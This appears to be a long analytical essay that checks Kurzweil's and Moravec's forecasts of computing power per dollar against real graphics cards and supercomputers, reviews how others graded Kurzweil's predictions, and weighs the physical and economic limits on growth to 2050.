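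History offers some support. Nordhaus estimates that price-performance grew by less than 30 per cent a year from 1960 to 1980. It then grew by about 80 per cent a year, so a forecast made in 1980 by extending the earlier rate would have been too low by a factor of at least 600 by 2000. The essay claims that anyone who extended an exponential trend by a decade at any time in the past century would have made the same kind of error.

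That claim fails for forecasts made around 2000. Apple's iBook laptop provided about 310 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999. Doubling every year would have raised this to about 5,200 trillion operations per second by 2023. The essay's example for that year is AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that provides about 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second for each $1,000. The simple exponential forecast would have been 65 times too high.

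The investor Steve Jurvetson has also kept Kurzweil's chart up to date. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes it as a double exponential, with computing power per $1,000 doubling every two years over the century and every year over the most recent thirty years. *122 Years of Moore's Law* (2021) argues that the lead passed from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips built for neural networks. It gives a total improvement of 10¹⁹, equivalent to one doubling every 1.9 years. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) extends the record to 128 years.

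Each dot on this chart is meant to show the best price-performance of its day, so the chart depends on choosing the right machines and placing them correctly. A reader of Jurvetson's *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016) complained that one of Kurzweil's points had moved from 2008 to 2004. Jurvetson replied that the historical points lined up when he overlaid the two charts, but the reader posted a comparison that still showed a mismatch. If price-performance doubles every year, a four-year shift amounts to a 16-fold difference.

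Kurzweil's updated chart, from the time of his 2024 book, starts in 1939, leaving out the decades with the most doubtful data. He puts the first machine at less than a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second per dollar, a Google computer at 130 billion and a newer Nvidia chip at 500 billion. By these figures, price-performance doubled about every year and a half on average. His 2001 formula gives almost the same average from 1939 to 2024, so the two ends of the chart can't show whether growth accelerated in between. But the formula predicts about 23 trillion calculations per second per dollar for 2024, nearly 50 times what he reports for the Nvidia chip.

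### Testing the curve on later machines

The 2023 essay predicts growth from a curve that its author fitted by eye to Kurzweil's. A commenter asked how well the curve would predict years left out of the fit, but the author didn't provide such a test. Kurzweil's formula can be tested this way on later machines, because he fitted it to twentieth-century ones.

The table compares the formula's prediction for 2023 with the RX 7600, which the essay describes as "on-trend". It also includes three straight lines and the gentler double exponential introduced alongside Kurzweil's formula. All five start from the formula's level in 2000.

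| Trend after 2000 | Prediction for 2023, trillion cps per $1,000 | Prediction divided by the RX 7600's 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 10,800 | 135 |
| Constant doubling every 1.2 years | 1,400 | 17 |
| The gentler curve | 210 | 2.6 |
| Constant doubling every 1.5 years | 100 | 1.3 |
| Constant doubling every 2.1 years | 5 | 0.06 |

Kurzweil's formula was the least accurate. It predicted the RX 7600's price-performance for 2016, about seven years before the card came out. Correcting for inflation since 2000 would raise the card's figure by less than a factor of two. The card's price also excludes the rest of the computer, which makes the formula look more accurate than it was.

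The test does not rule out all acceleration. The gentler curve and a steady doubling every 18 months both come close to the observed figure, and one graphics card is not enough to choose between them. For 2050, though, the gentler curve predicts about 60 times as much computing power as steady doubling does.

Numerical precision also affects the result. The essay's comparison table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion operations per second under an 8-bit heading, but a commenter pointed out that this was the card's general-purpose speed for longer numbers. With 8-bit numbers, its tensor cores can reach 661 trillion, or 1,321 trillion if half of the numbers are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. At $1,600, the card therefore provides between 52 and 826 trillion operations per second per $1,000, depending on which speed is used.

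The lowest of these figures implies a doubling every 1.6 years from the formula's level in 2000, and the highest implies a doubling every 1.3 years. Kurzweil could reasonably prefer the highest, since his curve was supposed to count simple neural-network calculations from 2000 onwards. Even that figure for the card is only one-thirteenth of the value his formula gives.

Another commenter, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware to argue that progress was slowing. A hundredfold gain starting in 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one ending with the RX 7600 took eleven. The list is weak evidence because AI Impacts had earlier found it dubious and failed to confirm its figure for 2015 after half an hour of trying.

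The essay's author replied to some of the objections by arguing that price-performance can improve without faster chips, because prices can fall. Nvidia has room to cut its prices. Its income statement for the year to January 2024 shows revenue of $61 billion and direct costs of $17 billion. But even if Nvidia sold at direct cost, leaving nothing for research, price-performance would double less than twice, and the gain could not be repeated. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had little room to cut prices, since it earned an operating profit of $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023.

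The essay predicted that computing power per dollar would rise about tenfold by 2030 if growth stayed exponential and about a thousandfold if it kept accelerating. The larger figure is too high even for an accelerating trend, since Kurzweil's formula gives a factor of about 260 between 2023 and 2030. Epoch's data show that computing power per dollar spent on AI chips rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, almost exactly the pace needed for a tenfold gain in seven years. The essay's doubling time of 0.93 years would have produced nearly an eightfold rise. Only the switch to Blackwell came close to that pace, and another generation of chips improving at the same rate would be better evidence for the essay's view than another point on the century-long chart.

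## Checking the dated milestones against real machines

Real machines have met most of Moravec's hardware dates and missed most of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's forecast for a $1,000 computer in 2009 came true if measured by peak speed, and his forecast for supercomputers came true about three years late. But in 2025, $1,000 bought at most about 3 per cent of the computing power he estimated for one human brain.

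The table gives two speeds for recent graphics cards. "Ordinary" speed is for general arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and "8-bit" speed is for multiplying grids of 8-bit numbers, the main work of a neural network. Both are peak speeds, which manufacturers calculate from the number of circuits and the clock rate. Supercomputer speeds are sustained speeds, as in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking that times machines solving a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Card prices are launch prices. The price of a whole computer is the card's price plus $400, the amount Kurzweil allowed for the other parts in 2010.

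| Forecast, operations per second | Date | Closest real machine | Price | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1978): 10¹² for $1 million | late 1980s | Virginia Tech cluster, 10¹³ by 2004 | $6 million | missed by roughly 10 to 15 years |
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ for $10 million | before 2010 | Virginia Tech cluster, 10¹³ by 2004 | $6 million | met early |
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ for $1,000 | by 2030 | computer with AMD RX 7600, 2.1 × 10¹³ ordinary, 2023 | $670 | met early |
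| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | before 2030 | computer with AMD RX 9070 XT, 4.9 × 10¹³ ordinary or 3.9 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit, 2025 | $1,000 | met in 8-bit, half-way in ordinary |
| Kurzweil (1992): 2 × 10¹⁶ in a personal neural computer | 2012 | Nvidia RTX 5090 card, 8.4 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit, 2025 | $2,000 | missed, still 24 times short in 2025 |
| Kurzweil (1999): 10¹² for $1,000 | 2009 | computer with Nvidia GTX 280, 0.9 × 10¹² ordinary | $1,000 | met at peak speed |
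| Kurzweil (1999, 2001): 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | 2009 or 2010 | Tianhe-1A, 2.6 × 10¹⁵, 2010 | $88 million | missed 8-fold, reached by 2013 |
| Kurzweil (1999): 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | 2019 | AMD RX 5700 XT card, 9.8 × 10¹² ordinary | $400 | missed about 130-fold |
| Kurzweil (2005): 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2020 | Nvidia RTX 3080 card, 3.0 × 10¹³ ordinary or 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit | $700 | missed 29-fold to 235-fold |
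| Kurzweil (2001): 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 card, 8.3 × 10¹³ ordinary or 6.6 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit | $1,600 | missed 48-fold to 390-fold |
| Kurzweil (2005): 10¹⁶ in a personal computer | 2025 | computer with AMD RX 9070 XT, as above | $1,000 | missed 26-fold to 205-fold |

Paul and Cox have no row because the publisher's accounts of their book contain no calendar date. The verdicts are slightly too favorable to the forecasters because they are based on launch prices, and shops often charged more, notably for the RTX 3080 during the chip shortage.

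### Supercomputers

Moravec himself pointed out the machine that met his supercomputer forecast. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintoshes and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The machine cost about $6 million, 60 per cent of the budget he had allowed, and was running about six years before his deadline. By Sandberg and Bostrom's conversion, his target of 10 million MIPS (million instructions per second) corresponds to about 4 trillion FLOP/s, so the measured speed was more than twice his target.

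The same cluster helps show when a forecast he had already given up came true. In 1978 he expected a trillion operations per second to cost $1 million by the late 1980s. The 1997 record-holder reached 1.5 trillion but cost about $47 million, while the Virginia Tech cluster cost $600,000 per trillion. The price therefore fell to $1 million sometime between the two machines.

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was much higher. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave 20 million billion calculations per second for 2009, and the 2001 essay gave the same figure for 2010. The Top500 leader in November 2009, Jaguar in Tennessee, sustained 1.8 million billion. A year later China's Tianhe-1A sustained 2.6 million billion, about an eighth of the target. IBM's Sequoia sustained 16 million billion in June 2012, with a peak just over 20 million billion, and Tianhe-2 passed the target in June 2013 by sustaining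 34 million billion.

Kurzweil had also been about three years early on a nearer milestone. His 2001 essay repeated IBM's projection that its Blue Gene machine would perform a million billion calculations per second by 2005. Blue Gene/L reached only about a quarter of that speed in 2005, and the first machine to sustain a million billion was IBM's Roadrunner, in 2008. Machines therefore reached both targets about three years late, although the later target was 20 times higher. Supercomputer speeds in that period grew about as fast as he expected, though larger budgets helped. Tianhe-1A cost about $88 million and Tianhe-2 about $390 million.

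Bostrom's date ranges for supercomputers were accurate. Blue Gene/L met the lower target on time. He gave 2015 to 2024 for the higher target of 10¹⁷, which the American machine Summit passed in 2018. Japan's Fugaku passed his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. However, Summit cost about $200 million, roughly four times as much as the 1997 machine he projected from.

### A $1,000 computer in 2009 and 2019

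In the 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer of 2009 would perform about a trillion calculations per second. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked this forecast correct. By his figures, a motherboard cost $100 or less and the other parts $300, leaving up to $600 for a graphics card. Nvidia's GTX 280 had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second and cost about $500, and an ATI card reached 2 trillion for about the same price.

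The verdict depends on whether the graphics card counts. Elsewhere in the same document, Kurzweil says the processors in business computers get most of their power from serial computation, "usually over two billion operations per second". That is about one five-hundredth of a trillion, although a processor core can do several arithmetic operations at once. That year, Moravec put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, or 10 billion instructions per second (quoted in Grace, 2015, *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*), which is a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure.

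Both men were right about the machines. A graphics card can approach its peak speed only when a program does the same simple thing to many numbers at once, and in 2009 few household programs other than games did so. A brain simulation or a neural network would suit the card well, so Kurzweil's choice fits the purpose of his forecast. That choice also made his forecast look better. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers gives 0.6 trillion for 2009. In 2004, ordinary computers had reached only a thirteenth of the formula's value for that year, but a 2009 computer with one of these cards reached 1.5 to three times the value for its year.

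The move to graphics cards was a one-time gain. Between 2009 and 2025, the peak speed of a $1,000 computer with a good card rose about 24-fold to 54-fold in ordinary arithmetic, while Kurzweil's formula gives an 84,000-fold increase over the same years.

The effect is already clear in his forecast for 2019. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars to match his figure for the brain. (Another passage of the book gives a price of $1,000.) The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) converted the price to about $6,000 and compared the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro. The computer ran at 11 trillion operations per second, which the post described as about 1,000 times too slow. It was actually about 1,800 times too slow, and that configuration cost over $10,000.

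An iMac Pro was a poor choice for the comparison because its price includes a high-quality screen and a workstation processor. AMD's RX 5700 XT, a $400 card from the same year, had a peak speed of nearly 10 trillion operations per second. Spending $6,000 on these cards would have bought about 150 trillion, roughly 1/130 of the figure for the brain. Some of Nvidia's cards from that year could also do 8-bit matrix arithmetic, which narrows the gap about tenfold but still leaves the forecast more than tenfold short in the best case.

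Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, listed a lower target from Kurzweil for 2020, 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. This is half the original target and matches the brain estimate in his 2005 book. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, the RTX 3080 fell short of it by a factor of 29.

### Kurzweil's formula in 2023 and 2026

Kurzweil's formula allows a closer test because it predicts a value for every year. For 2023, 3.4 raised to the power 1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 should buy 10^16.03, or about 10,800 trillion, calculations per second.

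Nvidia's RTX 4090 was the fastest gaming card on sale that year, at a list price of $1,600. It performs 82.6 trillion operations per second in ordinary arithmetic and 661 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, or 52 trillion and 413 trillion per $1,000. These speeds fall short of the formula by factors of 208 and 26, respectively.

The formula reaches 52 trillion in late 2015 and 413 trillion in mid-2018, so in 2023 the card was about seven years behind the curve by the first measure and four by the second. These delays are short because the curve rises so fast, and real hardware would take longer to reach the curve's 2023 value. A factor of 26 is 4.7 doublings, which would take eight years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the latest estimate for AI chips, or twelve years if it doubles every 2.5 years.

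For 2026 the formula gives 10^17.04, or about 110,000 trillion, ten times the value for 2023. Nvidia's successor to the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000. It was faster, at 105 trillion ordinary operations and 838 trillion 8-bit ones, but its price was higher by almost the same proportion. AMD's RX 9070 XT, which came out in March 2025 for $600, was better value.

| Card | Year tested | Ordinary speed, trillion per $1,000 | 8-bit speed, trillion per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula | Years behind the curve |
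|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2023 | 52 | 413 | 26 to 208 | 4 to 7 |
| RTX 5090 | 2026 | 52 | 419 | 260 to 2,100 | 7 to 10 |
| RX 9070 XT | 2026 | 81 | 650 | 170 to 1,350 | 7 to 10 |

The price-performance of Nvidia's flagship gaming card hardly changed in three years, so the card fell three more years behind the curve. Both newer cards date from early 2025. A later card would need over a hundred times their price-performance to be on the curve in 2026.

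These columns leave out an improvement Nvidia made in the RTX 5090. The card can multiply 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed, and twice as fast again if half the numbers are zeros in a suitable pattern. Nvidia advertised this highest speed, 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is still only 1/66 of the formula's figure for 2026.

Data-centre chips provide less speed for the money, because buyers also pay for large, fast memory and for connections between chips. In 2023, Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,600 and performed 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 65 trillion per $1,000. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI found for AI chips, that figure would have grown 2.5-fold by the end of 2025, to about 160 trillion. The formula's value for 2026 is nearly 700 times as high.

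### The same rules for both forecasters

Moravec's target for a $1,000 machine was 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. The next table applies the same choices to his target and to Kurzweil's formula, using the RTX 4090 in 2023. A number above 1 means the card was too slow, and a number below 1 means it was faster than needed.

| What counts | Trillion per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula for 2023 ÷ card | Moravec's target ÷ card |
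|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed, card only | 52 | 208 | 1.9 |
| 8-bit speed, card only | 413 | 26 | 0.24 |
| 8-bit speed, skipping zeros | 826 | 13 | 0.12 |
| 8-bit speed, allowing for inflation | 740 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 8-bit speed, half of peak | 207 | 52 | 0.48 |
| 8-bit speed, with $400 for the rest of the computer | 330 | 33 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary speed, half of peak, with the rest of the computer | 21 | 520 | 4.8 |
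| Ordinary speed × 100, for Kurzweil's cheap neural calculations | 5,200 | 2.1 | 0.02 |

Adjusting for inflation helps both forecasters, but by less than one doubling of computing power. US consumer prices rose by roughly 80 per cent between 2000 and 2023, so $1,000 in 2000 was equivalent to about $1,800 in 2023.

Using peak speed matters about as much, in the other direction. Tianhe-1A, which got much of its speed from graphics processors, sustained only 55 per cent of its peak on the Top500 benchmark, which involves solving equations and is favourable because the work divides easily among processors. It is therefore reasonable to assume half of peak for a program that suits the hardware, and less for other programs.

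Including the rest of the computer makes a bigger proportional difference when the card is cheap. Adding $400 for it raises the cost of an RTX 4090 by a quarter but more than doubles the cost of a $270 RX 7600.

Kurzweil's factor of 100 for neural-network calculations has the largest effect. Applied to the RTX 4090's ordinary speed, it would bring the card within about a factor of two of the formula in 2023. But the card's neural-network circuits run only 8 times as fast as its ordinary ones, or 16 times if they skip zeros. The 8-bit rows already include these speedups, so multiplying the 8-bit speed by 100 as well would count the same gain twice.

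Moravec's case for the factor is even weaker, because his figure for the brain already assumes very efficient programs. It is less clear whether he should get credit for 8-bit arithmetic. His rating formula for early computers gives less credit for shorter numbers, and applying it to a machine with the RTX 4090's memory makes an 8-bit operation worth about two-thirds of a 32-bit one. That would reduce the card's 413 trillion to about 280 trillion, still well above his target.

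Moravec's target may also be lower than 100 trillion FLOP/s. Grace used Sandberg and Bostrom's conversion to estimate that 100 million MIPS corresponds to about 30 trillion FLOP/s. In 2025, a $1,000 computer with an RX 9070 XT had a peak speed of 49 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic. By Grace's estimate, it reached the target nearly five years early, though at half its peak speed it would fall slightly short.

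Moravec's forecast fails if only the computer's main processor counts, as it apparently did in his estimate of 10,000 MIPS for 2009. Coyle and Hampton measured a doubling every 3.4 years until 2015 and about every six years afterwards. At those rates, 10,000 MIPS in 2009 would grow to only about 100,000 MIPS in 2025, a thousandth of his target. But Moravec counted Deep Blue's special chess chips when he rated it at 3 million MIPS, so excluding graphics processors would be stricter than his own practice.

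In 2009 Moravec wrote that falls in cost and size had "abated" since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which delayed his predicted date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown. In 2015 she found that recent hardware prices roughly matched his 1997 chart, which projected about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 for 2015. So far his original date has held up better than the revised one, if graphics cards are counted.

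Moravec scored better mostly because he gave a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. If he had kept his starting point of 310 MIPS for $1,000 in 1999 but aimed for Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, he would have predicted 2025 at the 1990s pace of one doubling a year. He would have missed by a factor of 31, even with the RX 9070 XT's 8-bit speed. Kurzweil's formula reaches Moravec's target in 2016. The RTX 3080 passed that target in 8-bit arithmetic by 2020, so Kurzweil would have been no more than four years early.

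The milestones therefore test a growth rate and a brain estimate together. Moravec's target was near enough in time that a moderate error in the growth rate could not accumulate much, and his 2030 deadline allowed for slower growth than he expected. His success doesn't confirm that computing power per dollar kept doubling every year, or that 100 million MIPS is enough to do the work of a brain.

### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

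In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent.

That percentage contains very little information about computing power, because most of the predictions concern subjects such as education, warfare, music and medicine. Only three give a checkable amount of computing power, and Kurzweil got all three right.

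| Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 | His grade | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer performs about a trillion calculations per second | correct | about a trillion at peak, using a graphics card |
| Supercomputers match the brain at 20 million billion | essentially correct | 1.8 million billion in November 2009 |
| Idle computers on the internet form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain | correct | 3.9 million billion for the largest network |

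The third grade is hard to defend. Volunteers were lending their idle computers to science, and the largest such project, Folding@home, used them to simulate how proteins fold. But Kurzweil's own figure for its speed is only a fifth of what the prediction required. He also mentions an analyst's guess that Google's servers could perform 20 to 100 million billion operations per second, but Google had bought those servers for its own use, so they weren't idle computers.

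After a critic called his supercomputer forecast "laughably wrong", Kurzweil argued that he had made his predictions for decades, not single years, and that IBM was already building Sequoia. He was right that the machine would arrive soon, but when growth is exponential, allowing a few extra years makes a forecast much easier to meet. His formula has computing power doubling about every 13 months around 2010, so allowing three extra years excuses a shortfall of about a factor of seven.

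He explained the principle with his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. He wrote that if this happened in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be essentially correct. His date for a $1,000 brain is too far off to be excused in the same way. The RX 9070 XT's 8-bit speed is about five doublings short of his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶. At doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years, $1,000 would buy that speed between about 2033 and 2037, at least ten years after his formula's date.

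Kurzweil also judged correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, with a transition from single-layer chips under way. This prediction bears on his claim that three-dimensional circuits would replace flat ones. He counted image sensors and tiny mechanical devices with stacked layers as three-dimensional chips, but he also reported that analysts expected chips with vertical connections through the silicon to make up only 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. For 2019, the book predicted that carbon nanotube lattices would be a prevalent form of computing circuitry, and they were not.

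The 86 per cent figure became better known than the method behind it. The 147 predictions were all for one year and came from one book, but *Futurist predictions*, a review of how well various forecasters have done, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis describing them as predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's".

Critics also complained about how Kurzweil words his predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) opens with his 2005 statement that computers would "disappear" by 2010. He meant that small processors would be embedded in clothes and surroundings, a much easier prediction to satisfy than the one most listeners would have understood. Forecasts that give a number and a price are harder to reinterpret, although "calculation" is loose enough to change a result by a factor of ten.

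Other people gave Kurzweil lower grades. In 2011, a reviewer in Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* went through the 12 predictions for 2009 in the book's timeline, beginning with a $1,000 computer that performs a trillion calculations per second. He thought only the prediction about wireless connections was arguably on the way to coming true, but he didn't score the items separately or explain what was wrong with the computer prediction. Kurzweil has the better case on the computer, since shops were selling the necessary cards.

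Volunteers recruited through an online forum later graded the 2009 predictions and found about half right and half wrong. A contributor to *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that their results differed from Kurzweil's partly because graders tend not to know about the newest products, while Kurzweil tends to believe that technologies are more advanced and widespread than they are. The volunteers and Kurzweil also divided the text into predictions differently, so their percentages are based on different lists.

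The predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers assessed up to 105 statements each. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that they judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide on the rest. The five statements that every assessor called false were about virtual reality and communication, such as three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch. These percentages cover far more than hardware, but they show the same pattern as the hardware milestones, with Kurzweil's forecasts for twenty years ahead much less accurate than his forecasts for ten.

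## Can growth continue to 2050?

Computing power per dollar could keep growing until 2050 at the slower rates that researchers have measured since 2005. Sustaining the faster of those rates would probably require a replacement for today's silicon transistors. Staying on Kurzweil's curve would be far harder, because by 2050 a $1,000 machine drawing 1,000 watts would have to perform each calculation with about a thousandth of the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit.

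### Earlier warnings of an end

Moravec had twice seen engineers predict the end of chip progress. In the mid-1970s, a chip held about 10,000 components, and its finest details were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Engineers warned that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would ruin such small components, that neighbouring wires would interfere, and that chips would overheat. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, placed the impurities more precisely, lowered the voltage and improved the insulation. Moravec wrote that these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, while the engineers who wrote the warnings were perfecting the old processes.

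In 1996, major articles again suggested that progress might end within a decade. Circuit features were approaching 0.1 micrometres, electrons would soon leak out of transistors by quantum tunnelling, heat was rising, and a new chip plant cost nearly a billion dollars. Moravec still expected existing methods to last another ten years. He forecast features smaller than 0.1 micrometres, memory chips with tens of billions of bits, and processors with over 100,000 MIPS. All three existed by about 2010.

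Transistors kept shrinking after that, much as Moravec's argument implied. In 2007 Intel introduced a new insulating material that reduced tunnelling. From 2011 it built transistors as upright fins, a design that researchers had tried in the 1990s and that gave better control over the current. Around 2019, manufacturers began printing chips with light of 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenth of the previous wavelength. But the 1996 warning about heat was largely right. Processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s because they could not shed more heat, so later gains had to come from doing more things at once.

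### The successors they expected

Towards the end of that decade, Moravec expected chips to include more and more single-electron transistors and quantum dots, tiny devices that switch through the interference of electron waves. They work better as they get smaller. In the 1990s they needed cooling to a few degrees above absolute zero, but he expected them to work at room temperature once they shrank to about 10 nanometres. He thought they would allow more than a thousand times as many components in the same area and might run a thousand times as fast.

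Researchers have made single-electron transistors that work at room temperature, but a stray charge nearby can change how they switch, and they carry too little current to drive long wires quickly. No manufacturer makes mainstream processors from them. Television makers use quantum dots in screens to produce pure colours. Ordinary transistors, meanwhile, shrank until their fins were less than 10 nanometres wide.

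Moravec also mentioned switches made of single molecules, which might fit a billion times more circuitry into a given volume. In 2007, a team from the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Los Angeles, built a molecular memory of 160,000 bits. Many of the bits were defective, and the switches wore out after a few uses. Moravec had said that humanlike robots would probably arrive without molecular or quantum computers, so the slow progress of such computers barely weakens his forecast.

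Kurzweil relied more heavily on a successor to Moore's law, which he expected to end by 2019 with transistor features only a few atoms wide. Transistors had more room to shrink than he had thought, since in 2019 the fins of the most advanced ones were still roughly 25 to 30 atoms wide and neighbouring transistors were more than 50 nanometres apart.

Kurzweil named the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon atoms that can act as a transistor, as one technology that could replace silicon. In 2019, around when he expected nanotubes or something like them to take over, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Nvidia's V100, a silicon chip from two years earlier, had 21 billion transistors, more than a million times as many.

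Three-dimensional circuits did arrive, but mainly in memory. Flash memory chips, which store data in phones and computers, went from 24 layers in 2013 to more than 300. Adding layers made them cheaper because manufacturers can etch holes through the whole stack at once. Each extra layer of logic in a processor, however, needs its own sequence of expensive steps, so stacking fits more transistors into a given area without making each one much cheaper.

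Heat is the other obstacle. A reader of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argued that most transistors in a deep stack would have to stay switched off, because stacking does not make each one more efficient. Kurzweil wrote that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than the brain, which by his estimate means 2 × 10²² calculations per second. If each calculation erased one bit at the energy the reader considered realistic, the cube would give off about 8,000 watts of heat, as much as several electric kettles.

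### What carried progress instead

The gains since 2010 came mostly from changing what chips do with their transistors. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the company's AI chips had become roughly a thousand times faster over ten years, and he divided that increase into four parts.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work at once, such as multiplying whole grids of numbers | 12.5 |
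| Smaller and better transistors | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |

These factors measure one chip's speed at running neural networks, so they overstate the gain per dollar and the gain for other programs. They still show that little of the decade's progress came from shrinking transistors.

Shorter numbers cannot provide the same gain indefinitely. Nvidia's newest chips already use 4-bit numbers for some work, and those can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers are also largely a one-time gain, because once nearly all of a chip's energy goes into useful arithmetic, little overhead is left to remove.

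Makers of AI chips place stacks of memory right next to the processor, so data arrive faster and keep the arithmetic circuits busy. They also build larger processors through advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one component. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, joins two processor chips and has 208 billion transistors, ten times as many as the V100. That is a doubling about every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The number of transistors per chip doubled only every three years. Packaging made up the difference, but a product with two large chips costs more to make than one with a single chip.

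This history supports part of Kurzweil's argument, since a new approach took over when the old one slowed. But GPUs, specialised circuits and stacked memory are all made from silicon transistors, so they share the limits on how little energy those transistors can use.

### The energy of a calculation

Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage of transistors as they made them smaller. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores for each volt) times the square of the voltage. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor would let a chip hold more transistors and run them faster without producing more heat per unit of area.

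In a typical generation, the factor was 1.4. Capacitance fell 1.4-fold and the square of the voltage fell twofold, so each switch used about 2.8 times less energy. Once the voltage stopped falling, each switch used only 1.4 times less energy, while the same area held twice as many transistors. Running them all at the old speed would have produced 40 per cent more heat.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current even when they are off. To run at a lower voltage without losing speed, a transistor must also turn on at a lower voltage, and reducing this threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage tenfold or more. Chips went from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 volts in the mid-2000s, which alone cut the energy per switch 17-fold. The drop since then, to around 0.75 volts, has cut it less than threefold. The end of voltage scaling removed much of the gain in speed that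 Kurzweil had expected from smaller circuits.

A more fundamental limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reader of the 2023 essay thought real circuits would need more than 100 × k × T, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, because at lower energies random thermal motion causes too many errors.

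Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each operation therefore uses 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 120 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But an 8-bit multiplication in an ordinary circuit takes a few hundred logic gates, most of which erase information, so this ratio overstates the chip's waste. If each operation involves 300 erasures, the chip uses about 400,000 times the minimum energy, and roughly 3,000 times the reader's more realistic figure.

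Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach that limit, because they also use energy to charge wires and lose it through leakage. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the minimum for each of these losses in CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit. Their central estimate was that energy efficiency could improve about another 200-fold. That improvement over the H100 would reduce the energy of an 8-bit operation to 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a 1,000-watt machine could perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ of them per second.

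Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) considered how far transistors can shrink and how many fit on a chip, and predicted that the speed of a single GPU would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ ordinary operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, at 1.05 × 10¹⁴, has already reached the bottom of that range. The former chip designer who commented on the 2023 essay doubted that progress in silicon would level off so soon. He expected the move to a new kind of component to slow growth for a while and thought AI might help design better chips, but he still bet against growth accelerating over the next ten years.

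### What chip plants and electricity cost

Energy use limits how much computing a given power supply can support. The price of computing also depends on manufacturing, which can improve or get worse while the physics stays the same.

A leading chip plant now costs around $20 billion, about twenty times the figure that alarmed people in 1996. Moravec argued then that cheaper plants could make the same chips in smaller quantities, at a higher price per chip. He took the high cost of plants as a sign of competition between large firms, not of approaching doom. Most competitors have since dropped out. More than twenty companies made the most advanced processors around 2000, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try to.

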